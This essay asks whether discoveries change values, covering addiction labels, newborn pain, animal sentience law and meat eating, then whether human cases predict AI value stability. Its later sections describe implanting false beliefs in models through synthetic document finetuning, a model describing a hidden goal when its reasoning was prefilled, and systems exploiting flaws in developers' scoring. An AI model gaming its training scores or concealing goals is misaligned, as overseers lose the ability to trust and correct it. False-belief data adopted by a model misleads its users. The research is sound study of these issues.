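*If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (De Brigard, 2010) reversed Nozick's thought experiment. De Brigard gave groups of 24 students versions of a scenario in which they learn that their whole life so far has been a computer program, and asked whether they would like to be unplugged. If people value reality as much as Nozick supposed, nearly all of them should say yes, but many chose to stay in the machine. De Brigard attributes this to *status quo bias*, a preference for whatever one already has. The same bias would explain why people refuse to enter Nozick's machine, so he argues that their refusal is not evidence that they value contact with reality.

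This is a good objection to Nozick, but it doesn't show that people value only their brain states. In one version, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison, and someone could value reality highly and still not want to go to prison for it. A woman might also stay because she can't bear to leave her husband. He may be part of a program, but she is thinking about him, not her own feelings. People also give reasons that have nothing to do with either view. In Nozick's first version, users come out of the machine every two years. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, when the philosopher Dan Weijers tested this version, 9% of those against plugging in said, in effect, that coming out would be depressing.

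These explanations predict different responses to a cheap, harmless drug that could produce the feeling of being loved. If people value the feeling, they would take the drug and let friendships lapse whenever friends became more trouble than the drug. If they value their friends, they might take it on a lonely evening but would not let it replace anyone. If status quo bias drives their choice, most adults would refuse the drug when it first appeared, but people who grew up with it would keep taking it. Surveys would then show a large change in values between generations, even though no individual had changed their mind.

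De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points to people who already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. This is weak evidence that people value only the feeling, because many of the friends they make there are real people. Wanting something is also different from liking it. If the drug made people want more of it, they would keep taking it whether or not they valued its effects, so we couldn't infer their values from their behaviour.

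### Leshner's argument and its critics

Addictive drugs already act directly on the systems behind wanting and liking, and their chemistry has entered a moral debate. In a 1997 article, "Addiction is a brain disease, and it matters", Alan Leshner, the director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued that drugs change the brain in lasting ways that make people use them compulsively, so an addicted person is ill and needs treatment. In *Science is Revolutionizing Our View of Addiction*, he hoped that science would at last replace ideology as the basis of drug policy. According to *How is acceptance of the brain disease model of addiction related to Australians' attitudes*, supporters of his view expected it to reduce stigma, and some saw it as a reason to treat addicted offenders instead of imprisoning them.

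Blithikioti, Fried and colleagues argue in *Reevaluating the brain-disease model of addiction* that the evidence for the model is weak. Programmes that reward people for staying off drugs often work, which would be surprising if addicted people had no control over their drug use. Many people recover without treatment, and researchers have found no brain abnormality that reliably identifies addiction. Everything people do involves the brain, so defenders of the model can't support it just by showing that addiction does too. Divorce, for example, presumably makes people depressed by affecting their brains, but people don't call it a brain disease.

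In 2021 several prominent researchers defended the model in *Addiction as a Brain Disease Revised*, while admitting that some of the criticisms had merit. According to Blithikioti and colleagues, the researchers limited the claim to severe cases and said that addiction makes bad choices more likely without removing choice altogether. This claim is easier to defend, but it provides a weaker excuse, because a person who could have stopped with great difficulty is more responsible than one who could not have stopped at all.

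Other critics deny that addiction must be either an illness or a vice. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* argues that addicted people can choose and can understand consequences, and that some social disapproval does them good. It cites the writer Susan Cheever, a former alcoholic, who says that watching her friends make fools of themselves when drunk helps her stay sober. Pickard's *Addiction and the Meaning of Disease* points out that whether addiction is a brain disease is a separate question from whether it helps to call it one. Experiments can test whether the label helps even if the first question is never settled.

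### What the label changes

*A US national randomized study to guide how best to reduce stigma*, by Kelly, Greene and Abry, reports the largest experiment on wording. In it, 3,635 American adults read about Alex, who was in treatment for opioid use. The staff taught Alex to understand this as a "problem", a "chronically relapsing brain disease" or one of four terms in between, depending on the version. On scales from 1 to 6, readers of the brain-disease version blamed Alex less than readers of the "problem" version did (4.13 against 4.49), but were less optimistic about recovery (3.70 against 3.87). They also saw Alex as slightly more dangerous (2.75 against 2.62), but did not want significantly more distance. These results closely resemble the pattern in the meta-analyses of stigma.

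The result for blame is weaker than it seems. The final blame scale had three statements, which said that Alex's addiction was genetic in origin, was likely to be inherited, and came entirely from a chemical imbalance. Disagreeing with them counted as blaming Alex. But someone who thinks Alex took opioids because of a terrible childhood would disagree with all three and might not blame Alex at all. The questionnaire also included a statement that Alex was not personally to blame, but the researchers dropped it because it didn't fit statistically with the other items.

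In *The Labels and Models Used to Describe Problematic Substance Use*, Pennington, Monk and colleagues (2023) used the same three statements and reported that the brain-disease label *increased* blame. They counted agreement with the statements as blame, meaning blame on genes. The average scores per statement were 2.87 for "brain disease" and 2.41 for "problem". Subtracting each score from 7 to reverse the scale gives 4.13 and 4.59, almost exactly what Kelly and colleagues found. Both studies therefore found that the label makes people somewhat readier to attribute addiction to genes and chemistry, but neither shows that it makes them blame Alex less.

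Pennington and colleagues also let participants punish Alex. Participants watched Alex answer questions on what they thought was a learning website, and could deduct up to 100 pence for each of three wrong answers. They deducted about 62 pence in total, whichever label they had read. The study had about 400 people in each group, enough to rule out all but a small effect. However, fining someone for a wrong answer is very different from punishing him for using drugs. The results for danger, social distance and optimism about recovery were inconclusive.

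*Conceptualizations of Addiction and Moral Responsibility* measured judgments of responsibility more directly, and the result was closer to what Leshner hoped for. People held addicted individuals less responsible when the description referred to brain disease than when it referred to choices and behaviour.

A larger experiment found no such effect on whether people hold addicted people responsible for crime. In *An Experimental Investigation Examining the Impact of Medical Association Statements* (2024), about half of roughly 5,000 people in South Carolina read that the American Medical Association, the Surgeon General and other authorities consider addiction a disease "rather than just a choice". Of these, 81.6% said addicted people should be fully responsible for their crimes, compared with 81.3% of the others. Fewer than one in ten in either group thought addiction should spare people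 punishment for theft, drug crimes or violence.

Fewer than 1% of the people the researchers emailed took part, so the percentages may not represent the state. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, but the statement also did not change whether people saw addiction as a disease or a choice. The experiment therefore shows that an announcement from medical authorities persuades few people, and provides little evidence about what they would do if they were persuaded.

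Most participants already thought that addiction was both a disease and a choice, and professionals can hold a similar view. *Alcohol use disorder and disability insurance in Switzerland* reports that lawyers, medical experts and therapists strongly agreed that alcohol use disorder is a disease. They agreed much less that it is a disease like cancer, for which the patient is not at fault, apparently because they thought patients had partly caused it. This is consistent with attribution theory. Leshner's account explains why someone can't easily stop drinking, but people may still blame them for starting.

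The label may also affect how addicted people see themselves. *Harms and benefits of discussing the brain disease model of addiction* (Casey, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) asked 34 people in treatment to imagine two support groups, one that discussed addiction as a brain disease and one that discussed it as a result of social stress. They expected the brain-disease group to leave them with less self-blame (effect size 0.40) but also a lower chance of recovery (0.57). These were only predictions, and people may be wrong about what would help them.

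Robinson and Berridge's work may challenge moral condemnation of addicts more directly than calling addiction a disease does. A man who despises addicts because he thinks they put their own pleasure before their children can accept that they have a brain disease and still despise them. He would find that harder if he learned that many of them no longer enjoy the drug much.

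## Do discoveries widen the range of beings that count?

The cook who reads that lobsters feel pain has to change how she cooks them, but she doesn't have to change her values. Similarly, some doctors who operated on newborn babies in the early 1980s doubted that a newborn could feel an operation, but presumably none of them thought it right to hurt a baby needlessly.

### Surgery on newborns

Surgeons can tie off the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart, if it doesn't close by itself soon after birth. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* cites a report from the 1980s that 77% of newborns who had this operation received only a muscle relaxant, with or without nitrous oxide (laughing gas). A muscle relaxant keeps a patient still but doesn't relieve pain, and nitrous oxide is a weak anaesthetic. But in *Search for Relief From Pain*, Strauss (1991), a doctor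 at a Californian newborn unit, called baseless a newspaper article's claim that almost all premature babies had until recently had surgery with no anaesthetic. Part of the disagreement may be over whether nitrous oxide counts as an anaesthetic.

Science had helped create the doubts about newborns' pain. *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (Kahler, 2001) reports a lecture in which the anaesthetist Benjamin Lee said people once believed children felt pain more intensely than adults. That belief changed in the late nineteenth century, when embryology and neuroscience were new.

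Anand and Hickey (1988, first published in 1987), in *Pain and Its Effects in the Human Neonate and Fetus*, review the reasons doctors later gave for doubting that newborns feel pain. Early researchers had pricked babies with pins and seen them move their whole bodies instead of pulling the limb away, which suggested that the cortex (the brain's outer layer) played no part. Some argued that babies could not interpret pain without memories of it, and others that a high pain threshold would protect them during birth. Doctors also pointed out that newborns' nerves lack much of their myelin, the coating that speeds up signals. Anand and Hickey answered that adults' pain signals also travel along fibres with little or no myelin, and that the signals travel a shorter distance in a small body.

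### The 1987 trial

*Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (Anand, Sippell and Aynsley-Green, 1987) studied 16 premature babies who needed surgery to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, which was ordinary care at the time. Eight also received fentanyl, a strong opioid. The babies without fentanyl released much more adrenaline and other stress hormones during surgery, and they were still breaking down more muscle protein two and three days later. They also had more trouble with circulation and metabolism.

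The first trial included only 16 babies, but in a second trial of 36, newborns given a different anaesthetic also had a weaker stress response. Neither trial measured what the babies felt. Anand and Hickey admitted that their evidence could not show whether a newborn's pain is like an older child's, but they still concluded that "humane considerations should apply as forcefully" to newborns as to other patients.

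A doctor who thought newborns felt nothing could still accept the trial's result and use fentanyl because babies recover better with it. The trial gave doctors a new way to keep babies alive, which they already wanted to do, as well as evidence that their concern about pain applied to newborns. So we can't take everything that followed as a widening of moral concern.

### Research or parents?

Medical opinion about newborn pain changed quickly. CMQ's *Does the Fetus Feel Pain* (1996) compares two surveys of children's anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland. In 1988, 13% thought that babies less than a week old feel no pain, and 23% were undecided. In the later survey, all respondents thought that newborns feel pain, and nine in ten always or usually gave opioids for major surgery.

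But most of these anaesthetists already believed in 1988 that newborns feel pain. They were still reluctant to prescribe painkillers, according to *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988). A recent review, *Fetal Pain*, says that doctors in the 1980s gave the risks of opiates as their reason, not evidence that babies felt no pain. Anaesthetics could stop a baby's breathing or make its blood pressure collapse. *Anesthesia and the Developing Brain* attributes the change in practice to safer drugs, specialist anaesthetists and the pulse oximeter, which monitors oxygen in the blood.

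Safety can't be the whole explanation, because a team had shown in 1981 that premature babies could safely be given fentanyl. Anand and Hickey point out that even this team justified using it by citing "philosophic objections" to the usual practice, and gave no physiological reason. The trial added evidence that withholding it was dangerous too. In *Neonatal pain*, a later survey of newborn specialists, doctors said that the stress of pain could be more dangerous than painkillers.

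Parents also pressed for change. Jeffrey Lawson weighed 1 pound 11 ounces when surgeons in Washington closed his ductus, a blood vessel near the heart. He received a muscle relaxant but no anaesthetic, although a doctor had assured his mother, Jill Lawson, that he would be anaesthetised. She found out when she read his records after he died. Oxford University Press' *Why is pain in children ignored?* (2013) describes how she wrote dozens of letters and met with condescension until the Washington Post published her story. Dozens of other news reports followed, "because every mother knew that babies feel pain."

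Anand's colleagues were at first lukewarm about his research, according to Bernard Becker Medical Library's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History* (2019). Then newspapers attacked him for operating on babies without anaesthesia, although those babies had received the usual care. The newspapers later printed apologies. In 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics declared that doctors now had safe ways to anaesthetise newborns. Lee thought public pressure had changed practice faster than research alone would have. *To know where we came from* (Andersen, 2020) gives the Lawsons' story as much weight as the trial.

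The trial and the newspaper story came out within about a year of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Minor procedures are a useful comparison because the same research applies to them, but they never caused a similar scandal. For example, nurses in intensive care prick newborns' heels many times to draw blood. *Vulnerability and Pediatric Pain* (van Rysewyk, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which babies underwent an average of between 7.5 and 17.3 painful procedures a day, most without pain relief. *Pain assessment and management practices in Hungarian neonatal intensive care units* describes a unit where 68.5% of procedures were done without pain relief. Breastfeeding, holding the baby against a parent's skin or giving it a little sugar solution would reduce the pain and cost almost nothing.

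A heel prick is much less serious than heart surgery, so some of the difference is reasonable. But almost forty years after the trial, the staff of these units know and care that babies feel pain, and they still often do nothing about it. So I think the campaign deserves much of the credit for how fast surgery changed.

### What Darwin changed

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that the minds of humans and the higher animals differ in degree, not in kind. This undercut the belief that animals didn't matter because God made humans separately. But many people already thought they should be kind to animals. The British Parliament had outlawed cruelty to cattle in 1822, 37 years before *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin hated cruelty, but he defended painful experiments on animals when physiologists could learn something from them.

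Accepting evolution might also affect how people treat one another. *Bigotry and the Human–Animal Divide* (Syropoulos et al., 2022) analysed surveys of more than 60,000 people in 45 countries. People who did not believe that humans evolved from other animals tended to be more prejudiced, for example against immigrants and black people in the United States. How similar to animals people felt seemed to explain part of the link.

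These are correlations, and people who reject evolution also differ from others in religion, politics and education. In some of the studies, the link remained after the researchers controlled for religious and political views, but a handful of survey questions can measure those views only roughly. Accepting evolution also doesn't prevent people from holding others in contempt, since the eugenicists who had Carrie Buck sterilised generally accepted it.

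### Evidence of feeling in crabs and octopuses

*Sentience* is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain or pleasure. For the British government, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, examined more than 300 studies of octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and their relatives. They looked for eight things:

1. The animal has nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to damage.
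2. It has brain regions that combine information from different sources.
3. Its nociceptors connect to those regions.
4. Painkillers or local anaesthetics change how it responds to injury.
5. It weighs a threat against a reward, for instance by putting up with a shock to keep a good shelter but not a poor one.
6. It protects itself flexibly when injured or threatened.
7. It learns to associate events with harm, and doesn't merely become more or less sensitive.
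8. When injured, it values a painkiller, for instance by choosing the place where it received one.

No single criterion proves sentience. An animal could easily have nociceptors, for example, and feel nothing. Birch and colleagues called the evidence "very strong" if they had high or very high confidence that an animal met at least seven criteria, "strong" for five and "substantial" for three.

| Animals | Criteria met with high or very high confidence | Evidence of sentience |
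|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | very strong |
| True crabs | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 | strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 1, 2, 3, 7 | substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 1, 2, 4 | substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 1, 2 | below the lowest grade |
| Penaeid shrimps | 1 | below the lowest grade |

The low scores reflect a lack of research, since no group clearly failed any criterion. Birch and colleagues therefore recommended protecting all of these animals, just as existing law protects every vertebrate even though scientists have studied only a few species closely. This is reasonable, but it gives unstudied shrimp the same protection as well-studied crabs. The thresholds of three, five and seven criteria are also conventions.

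Anand and Hickey's evidence about newborns was similar. They described nerve endings, a working cortex, connections between the two by about 24 weeks of gestation, and reactions that anaesthetics reduced. Researchers could not observe the feeling itself in either case.

### From the report to the law

The report appeared in November 2021, while the House of Lords was considering an animal sentience bill that covered only vertebrates. The Lords agreed to a government amendment adding octopuses, squid, crabs and lobsters, according to UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill completes passage through Parliament* (2022). The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* defines "animal" to include every cephalopod mollusc and decapod crustacean.

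The Act places duties on ministers, not on cooks or fishermen. It set up a committee that can report on whether a government policy takes proper account of animals' welfare, and a minister must respond to each report in Parliament, according to FAOLEX's summary of the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022). The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which prohibits causing animals unnecessary suffering, covers only vertebrates. Birch and colleagues recommended extending it and banning the boiling of these animals alive without stunning wherever a more humane method is available. A-LAW's *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* (2023) still treated the extension of the 2006 Act as an open question. In December 2025 the government said that boiling crabs and lobsters alive was not acceptable, and promised guidance.

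Crabs had lost some protection earlier. In 1986 Britain banned the practice of tearing off a crab's claws and throwing the crab back into the sea. A European regulation overrode the ban in 2000, although nobody had discovered in the meantime that crabs don't suffer from it.

In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which hundreds of others later signed. It finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. The signatories consider it irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect an animal. Washington State banned octopus farming in March 2024 and California in September, though neither state had any octopus farms.

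Giving moral weight to insects would demand far more of us. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers the principle that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity, together they count for as much as 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the world's population. Schwitzgebel notes that readers can either put insects first or reject the principle. People who discover that a value covers a new case may therefore abandon the value.

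### Farmed animals

The evidence that chickens feel pain is better than the evidence that lobsters do. In 2000 Danbury and colleagues offered chickens two feeds, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate proportionally more of the drugged feed than healthy birds did, and the proportion rose with the severity of the lameness. Birch and colleagues' eighth criterion describes this kind of behaviour, and they found little evidence of it in any crab or lobster.

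People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat. Most are chickens, and the American law that requires humane slaughter does not cover poultry. The world produces about five times as much meat as in 1961, roughly twice as much per person. Gallup found that 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and 4% in 2023. Some laws have improved. In 1999, for example, the European Union decided to ban the barren battery cage for hens from 2012. But the overall trend is not what we would expect if people adjusted their conduct to the evidence on pain.

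Most people who eat meat also say they dislike hurting animals, a conflict that psychologists call the *meat paradox*. One way to reduce the conflict is to value the animal less. Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave students either dried beef or nuts to eat. Those who had eaten beef then reported feeling less obligation to show concern for animals and gave a cow lower moral status. The experiment was small, but the students differed only in what they had just eaten, so it is better evidence that eating meat affects these views than a survey of vegetarians and meat eaters would be.

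Piazza and Loughnan (2016) told meat eaters that a tapir, an invented species or a pig was either intelligent or unintelligent. People gave the tapir and the invented animal higher moral standing when told they were intelligent, but did not do the same for the pig. Other participants predicted that learning how clever pigs are would make people care more about them. This is an unusual kind of motivated reasoning, because people can accept that pigs are intelligent and still not apply a principle they use for other animals.

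### Why newborns gained faster

Cost is the most obvious difference. Fentanyl for a baby is cheap, and the trial suggested that it prevented complications. Sparing chickens pain would mean slower-growing breeds, more space and more expensive meat, or no meat. But a low cost doesn't guarantee that people will act. Sugar solution is cheaper than fentanyl, and many newborns still don't get it for a heel prick.

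Guilt probably mattered as well. A surgeon who accepted Anand's findings had to accept that he might have tortured his patients. But the parents and newspaper readers who demanded a change had done nothing wrong, and they greatly outnumbered the surgeons. Almost everyone has eaten chicken, so someone who concludes that eating it is wrong has to think differently about his own dinners and his mother's cooking.

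The values also differed in strength. People already thought that a baby's pain mattered as much as anyone's, so they only had to learn that it existed. Most people accept that animals should not suffer unnecessarily, but they consider food production a good enough reason for suffering. Research can show that this value applies to chickens, but not that it should outweigh the benefit of cheap food.

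The bans on octopus farming suggest that cost and guilt matter more than how strongly people hold the value. Few people care more about octopuses than about pigs, but octopus farming is easy to ban where nobody does it. The European ban on battery cages is evidence against this, since it cost farmers money for the sake of hens. But the costs were modest, and the farmers had more than twelve years to prepare.

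If this account is right, evidence of sentience should change the law fastest where few people earn a living from the animal or eat it. Octopus farming should be harder to ban in Spain, where a company has planned a large farm, than in California. People may also be slow to accept evidence of consciousness in AI systems that they rely on for their work. If countries with large industries acted on new evidence as quickly as countries with none, that would count against the account.

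An experiment could test whether eating meat keeps people from accepting evidence that animals feel pain. Researchers could give several thousand randomly chosen households a free substitute good enough that they stopped buying chicken for a year, and give other households vouchers of the same value. They would then tell half of each group about the lame birds and the painkiller. If people resist the evidence because they eat chicken, the news should increase support for chicken welfare laws more in the households that had stopped. If the news had equally little effect on both groups, people probably believe chickens feel pain but don't think it matters much.

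## Are people a good guide to how AI systems will change?

Most people who learn that chickens feel pain go on eating chicken. An AI system might respond differently, since it doesn't eat chicken and has no habit to justify. How well the human cases predict changes in AI systems depends on why people reacted as they did and whether AI systems share those reasons.

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that their field should study people much more closely, because people are the only known minds with both general intelligence and values. Their example is a standard puzzle about how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Researchers had tried to design an idealised agent that could recognise diamonds whatever physics it came to believe. Turner and Pope thought there was no good reason to look for a solution there.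 Some people already care about diamonds, so there must be an explanation of how a mind comes to do so, even if nobody knows it yet.

Turner and Pope want to find the mechanism by which many people turn out well, rather than conclude from those people that AI systems will too. A defender of their argument pointed out that no bird can lift a ton, but the principles behind bird flight also work for aircraft that can. Much of the evidence about blame, stigma and sexual orientation is only a start towards finding a mechanism, because it shows how people's attitudes changed but only partly explains why.

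### An accident of evolution?

A common reply is that human values are an accident of our evolutionary history. A contributor to the discussion *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard* says that they like vanilla ice cream but don't infer that every advanced alien species will like it too.

Turner answers a similar argument in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*. Evolution built the brain's reward system, but each person's values form during their life and differ from what that system rewards. This has happened billions of times in slightly different conditions, so we have more than one case to learn from. But all those people had much the same reward system, so we can learn from them how much upbringing matters, but little about a mind that learns from different rewards.

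The vanilla argument is also about which values a mind acquires. Whatever those values are, the mind could keep them after a discovery. For example, aliens who hated vanilla might still hate it after learning chemistry.

Another critic of Turner and Pope, whose objection is harder to answer, thought people seem good at keeping their values only because they look back and call whatever survived their "true values". Before reliable contraception, people seemed to value sex and having children together. Many now enjoy sex without wanting children, and don't feel that they have betrayed a value. Their great-grandparents would probably have disagreed with one another about whether this counted as keeping the old value.

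In a debate that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the economist Robin Hanson says that values about gender, family, work and religion have changed greatly. He asks whether people who worry about AI fear faster change or a different kind of change. Anyone who finds the human record reassuring has to explain why so much change should count as stability.

### Drives and approval

People have mostly reacted to scientific discoveries by changing their beliefs more than their values, and a reasonable starting forecast is that AI systems will do the same. Each difference between people and AI systems makes this forecast more or less likely to be right.

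People have innate drives that persist whatever they believe. Someone who decides that hunger is only a signal in the brain will still get hungry. An AI system has no such drives unless its training produces something similar, so its values may be less stable than a person's.

One human drive may have the opposite effect. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* that people have an innate "Approval Reward", which makes them feel good when someone they are dealing with is pleased with them, or when they only imagine that person's approval. He thinks this is why people want to have admirable desires, and why someone can be glad that their values changed at university. An agent without this drive would judge a change in its desires only by whether it helped satisfy its existing desires, so it would resist most changes.

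Byrnes therefore expects agents without Approval Reward to hold their goals more firmly than people do, though he says they could still have ontological crises. Language models imitate people, so they behave to some extent as if they had the drive, and may be more open to change. He doesn't know whether this would last in more powerful systems, and the brain circuit behind his theory is still hypothetical.

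### Social pressure

Unlike a language model, a person who loses their faith may also lose friends, which gives them a reason to resist the change or keep quiet about it. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other people's ratings and had a chance to revise their own. The researchers gave each model a participant's demographic details and personality scores, and showed it the same ratings the participant had seen.

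The models changed their ratings more than the people did. Among people, the gap between a person's first rating and the others' average had a correlation of about 0.32 with how far that person then moved. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and significantly higher for eight. The researchers used models they could run on their own computers, and the statements were true or false claims, not values. Still, the result suggests that language models are more likely than people to change when those around them do. If everyone around a model held ordinary values, the same tendency would keep the model's values steady.

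Other people also restrain how someone acts when her values change. A cashier who stops believing in honesty may still not steal, because she would lose her job. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems lack the social norms and institutions that make it fairly safe to delegate work to people. *Alignment is social* describes the basic alignment problem of human societies as getting self-interested people to act well toward others, and criticises AI researchers for concentrating on individual preferences. Human values may therefore look more stable than they are, partly because other people supervise behaviour. An AI system without such supervision could act on changed values sooner.

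### Facts and character in the same network

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why a language model's beliefs and character may be hard to separate. A model first learns to predict text, which requires imitating many kinds of characters. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. The model stores what it knows about the world and about the Assistant in the same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

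A factual statement about the Assistant can therefore change how it behaves. One model was trained on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. A person wouldn't start speaking German after reading that they speak it. This difference makes an AI system's values less stable than a person's when it learns something about AI systems, though discoveries about other subjects, such as lobsters, need not have the same effect.

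An AI system might also gain better access to its own workings than any person has to theirs. If it could trace its honesty to particular training examples, it would have a far more specific debunking argument than Street's. But this access could help it translate its values. A robot that knew exactly what its concept of a coin responded to would find it easier to look for coins among particles. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

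A model's picture of itself may now come largely from human writing. Marks and colleagues report that when asked why humans crave sugar, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes described running code on its own laptop. Such a system has more to correct than a person who learns that her thoughts depend on her brain, so accurate self-knowledge could change it more.

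### Changing, copying and retraining

A man who wishes he didn't want sweets has to resist them every day, but an AI system might be able to delete such a desire. Byrnes expects that a system with something like Approval Reward could change itself even more than people do when they reflect on their desires. A system without it would mostly use that ability to get better at pursuing what it already wanted.

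Copying could make values more stable. Before accepting a change, a system could save a copy of itself and later ask the copy to judge the result, which no person can do. But only a system that cared about its old values would have a reason to do this. Neither human cases nor human writing offers much guidance on how the Assistant would behave in these situations. Marks and colleagues point out that few fictional characters work with many copies of themselves or live comfortably without lasting memories.

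Developers can also keep training a system after it has learned something important. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a trade-off. If training keeps shaping a system's desires, the system may learn to exploit flaws in how its developers score it. If training stops shaping them, its values may depend on the order in which it learned things, and it will have to work out for itself how they apply to new cases. Continued training could reverse a change in values or cause one, so it makes the human record less relevant without shifting the forecast in either direction.

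### The speed and size of the shift

Dai points out that losing faith is a mild change compared with moving to unfamiliar physics. This matters more for AI than for people. People who learn physics keep their everyday picture of the world, and their values with it, but an AI system that did all its reasoning in terms of the new physics would have no everyday picture to return to.

In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the researcher Stuart Armstrong contrasts extreme changes of ontology with painting a car a slightly different colour. The repainted car is obviously still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology it may be unclear how to apply the old concept at all. Most of the human cases are closer to the repainted car, which is probably the most important reason to expect AI values to be less stable than human ones.

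AI systems might also change faster than people do. Americans took decades to accept same-sex marriage, and they argued about it throughout. If an AI system went through a comparable change overnight, its developers would have little time to notice a mistake.

### Which human mechanisms might carry over

If the Assistant is built from human characters, it should share some of the mechanisms that produced the results in people. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that models represent traits such as secrecy in the same way for human characters and for the Assistant. When researchers strengthen one of these representations, the Assistant shows more of the trait. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour their account explains.

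Motivated reasoning seems to carry over poorly from people to AI models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He et al., 2026) repeated four political studies with ten models, without giving them a personality or a party. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party allegiance moved closer to their party's position on an energy law. Across the four studies, no model's answers correlated strongly with people's, and some of the correlations were negative. Many comparisons were impossible because the models so often gave no opinion. Earlier studies found bias more like people's when researchers gave models a political identity, so a model may show motivated reasoning only when it plays someone with a side to defend.

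A model may also reason about itself in a way that resembles essentialism. When researchers wrote the opening of Claude's private reasoning to mention hiding a secret goal, Claude wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a common aim of dangerous AI in stories. It seems to have inferred its own nature from what people write about AI systems in general.

The judgements in the table are tentative, and those about attribution and new cases are based more on reasoning about how models learn than on direct tests.

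| Mechanism | Effect in people | Likely counterpart in language models? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | They blame others less for what those others can't control | Yes | To predict human writing, a model has to learn which excuses people accept |
| Essentialism | They expect members of a group to share a fixed nature | Partly | Models learn human stereotypes, including stereotypes about AI |
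| Motivated reasoning | They accept findings that suit their side | Weak, unless the model plays a partisan | Pate and colleagues did not find the human pattern in models without a persona |
| Extension to new cases | They apply an old value to newborns or lobsters | Yes, perhaps more readily | A model has no meals or income at stake, though it may copy the exceptions people make |

### How far should human cases move a forecast?

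The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that values are either sturdy, surviving 80% of major discoveries, or fragile, surviving 40%. Suppose also that, before looking at any evidence, we think an AI system's values are equally likely to be sturdy or fragile. The chance that they survive the system's next major discovery is then 60%, halfway between 80% and 40%.

Now we examine ten human cases and find that values survived in eight. Each survival is twice as likely if human values are sturdy as if they are not (0.8 ÷ 0.4), and each failure is a third as likely (0.2 ÷ 0.6). Multiplying these ratios for all ten cases gives 2⁸ × (1/3)², or about 28. If we started with even odds, the odds that human values are sturdy are now about 28 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

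If AI values were certain to be like human ones in this respect, the forecast would rise from 60% to 79%. But if there is only a 30% chance that the human cases are relevant, and otherwise they are no evidence about AI, the probability that AI values are sturdy is 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 64%. The forecast is then 0.64 × 80% + 0.36 × 40%, or about 66%.

Collecting more human cases would hardly change the forecast. Even if a thousand cases made us certain that human values are sturdy, it would still be 66%. Doubling the chance that human cases are relevant to AI, to 60%, would raise the forecast to 71%. This supports Turner and Pope's emphasis on mechanisms, because learning why human values survive is the main way to find out whether an AI system's values would too.

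The forecast also depends on how we classify the cases. Suppose that in two of the eight cases we counted as survivals, people had changed their values and later said the new ones were what they had wanted all along. There would then be six survivals and four failures, which slightly favours the view that values are fragile, and the forecast would fall to 59%, just below where it started.

How relevant the human cases are also depends on the discovery. We might give them a 30% chance of being relevant when a system learns that lobsters feel pain, but only 5% when it adopts an unfamiliar physics. At 5%, the original eight survivals in ten would raise the forecast only from 60% to 61%.

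## What happens to an AI system's values when its beliefs change

Researchers can make a language model believe something false and compare it with an unaltered copy to see what else has changed, which they can't do with people. Most of these experiments have tested only whether the model adopts the belief, but some also show how the belief affects the model's behavior.

### Implanting a false belief

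Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, taught models false facts, for example that a cake should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers first described in detail a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then listed kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised them. Finally, the researchers trained the target model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were part of its original training text.

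Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, came to act on a wide range of false claims, but it only partly adopted the most absurd ones. After reading that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers described both the false law and the real one, in which gravity weakens with the square of distance, and asked which was more likely, it picked the real one. Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves as though the claim were true, so by their definition this model only partly believed the false law.

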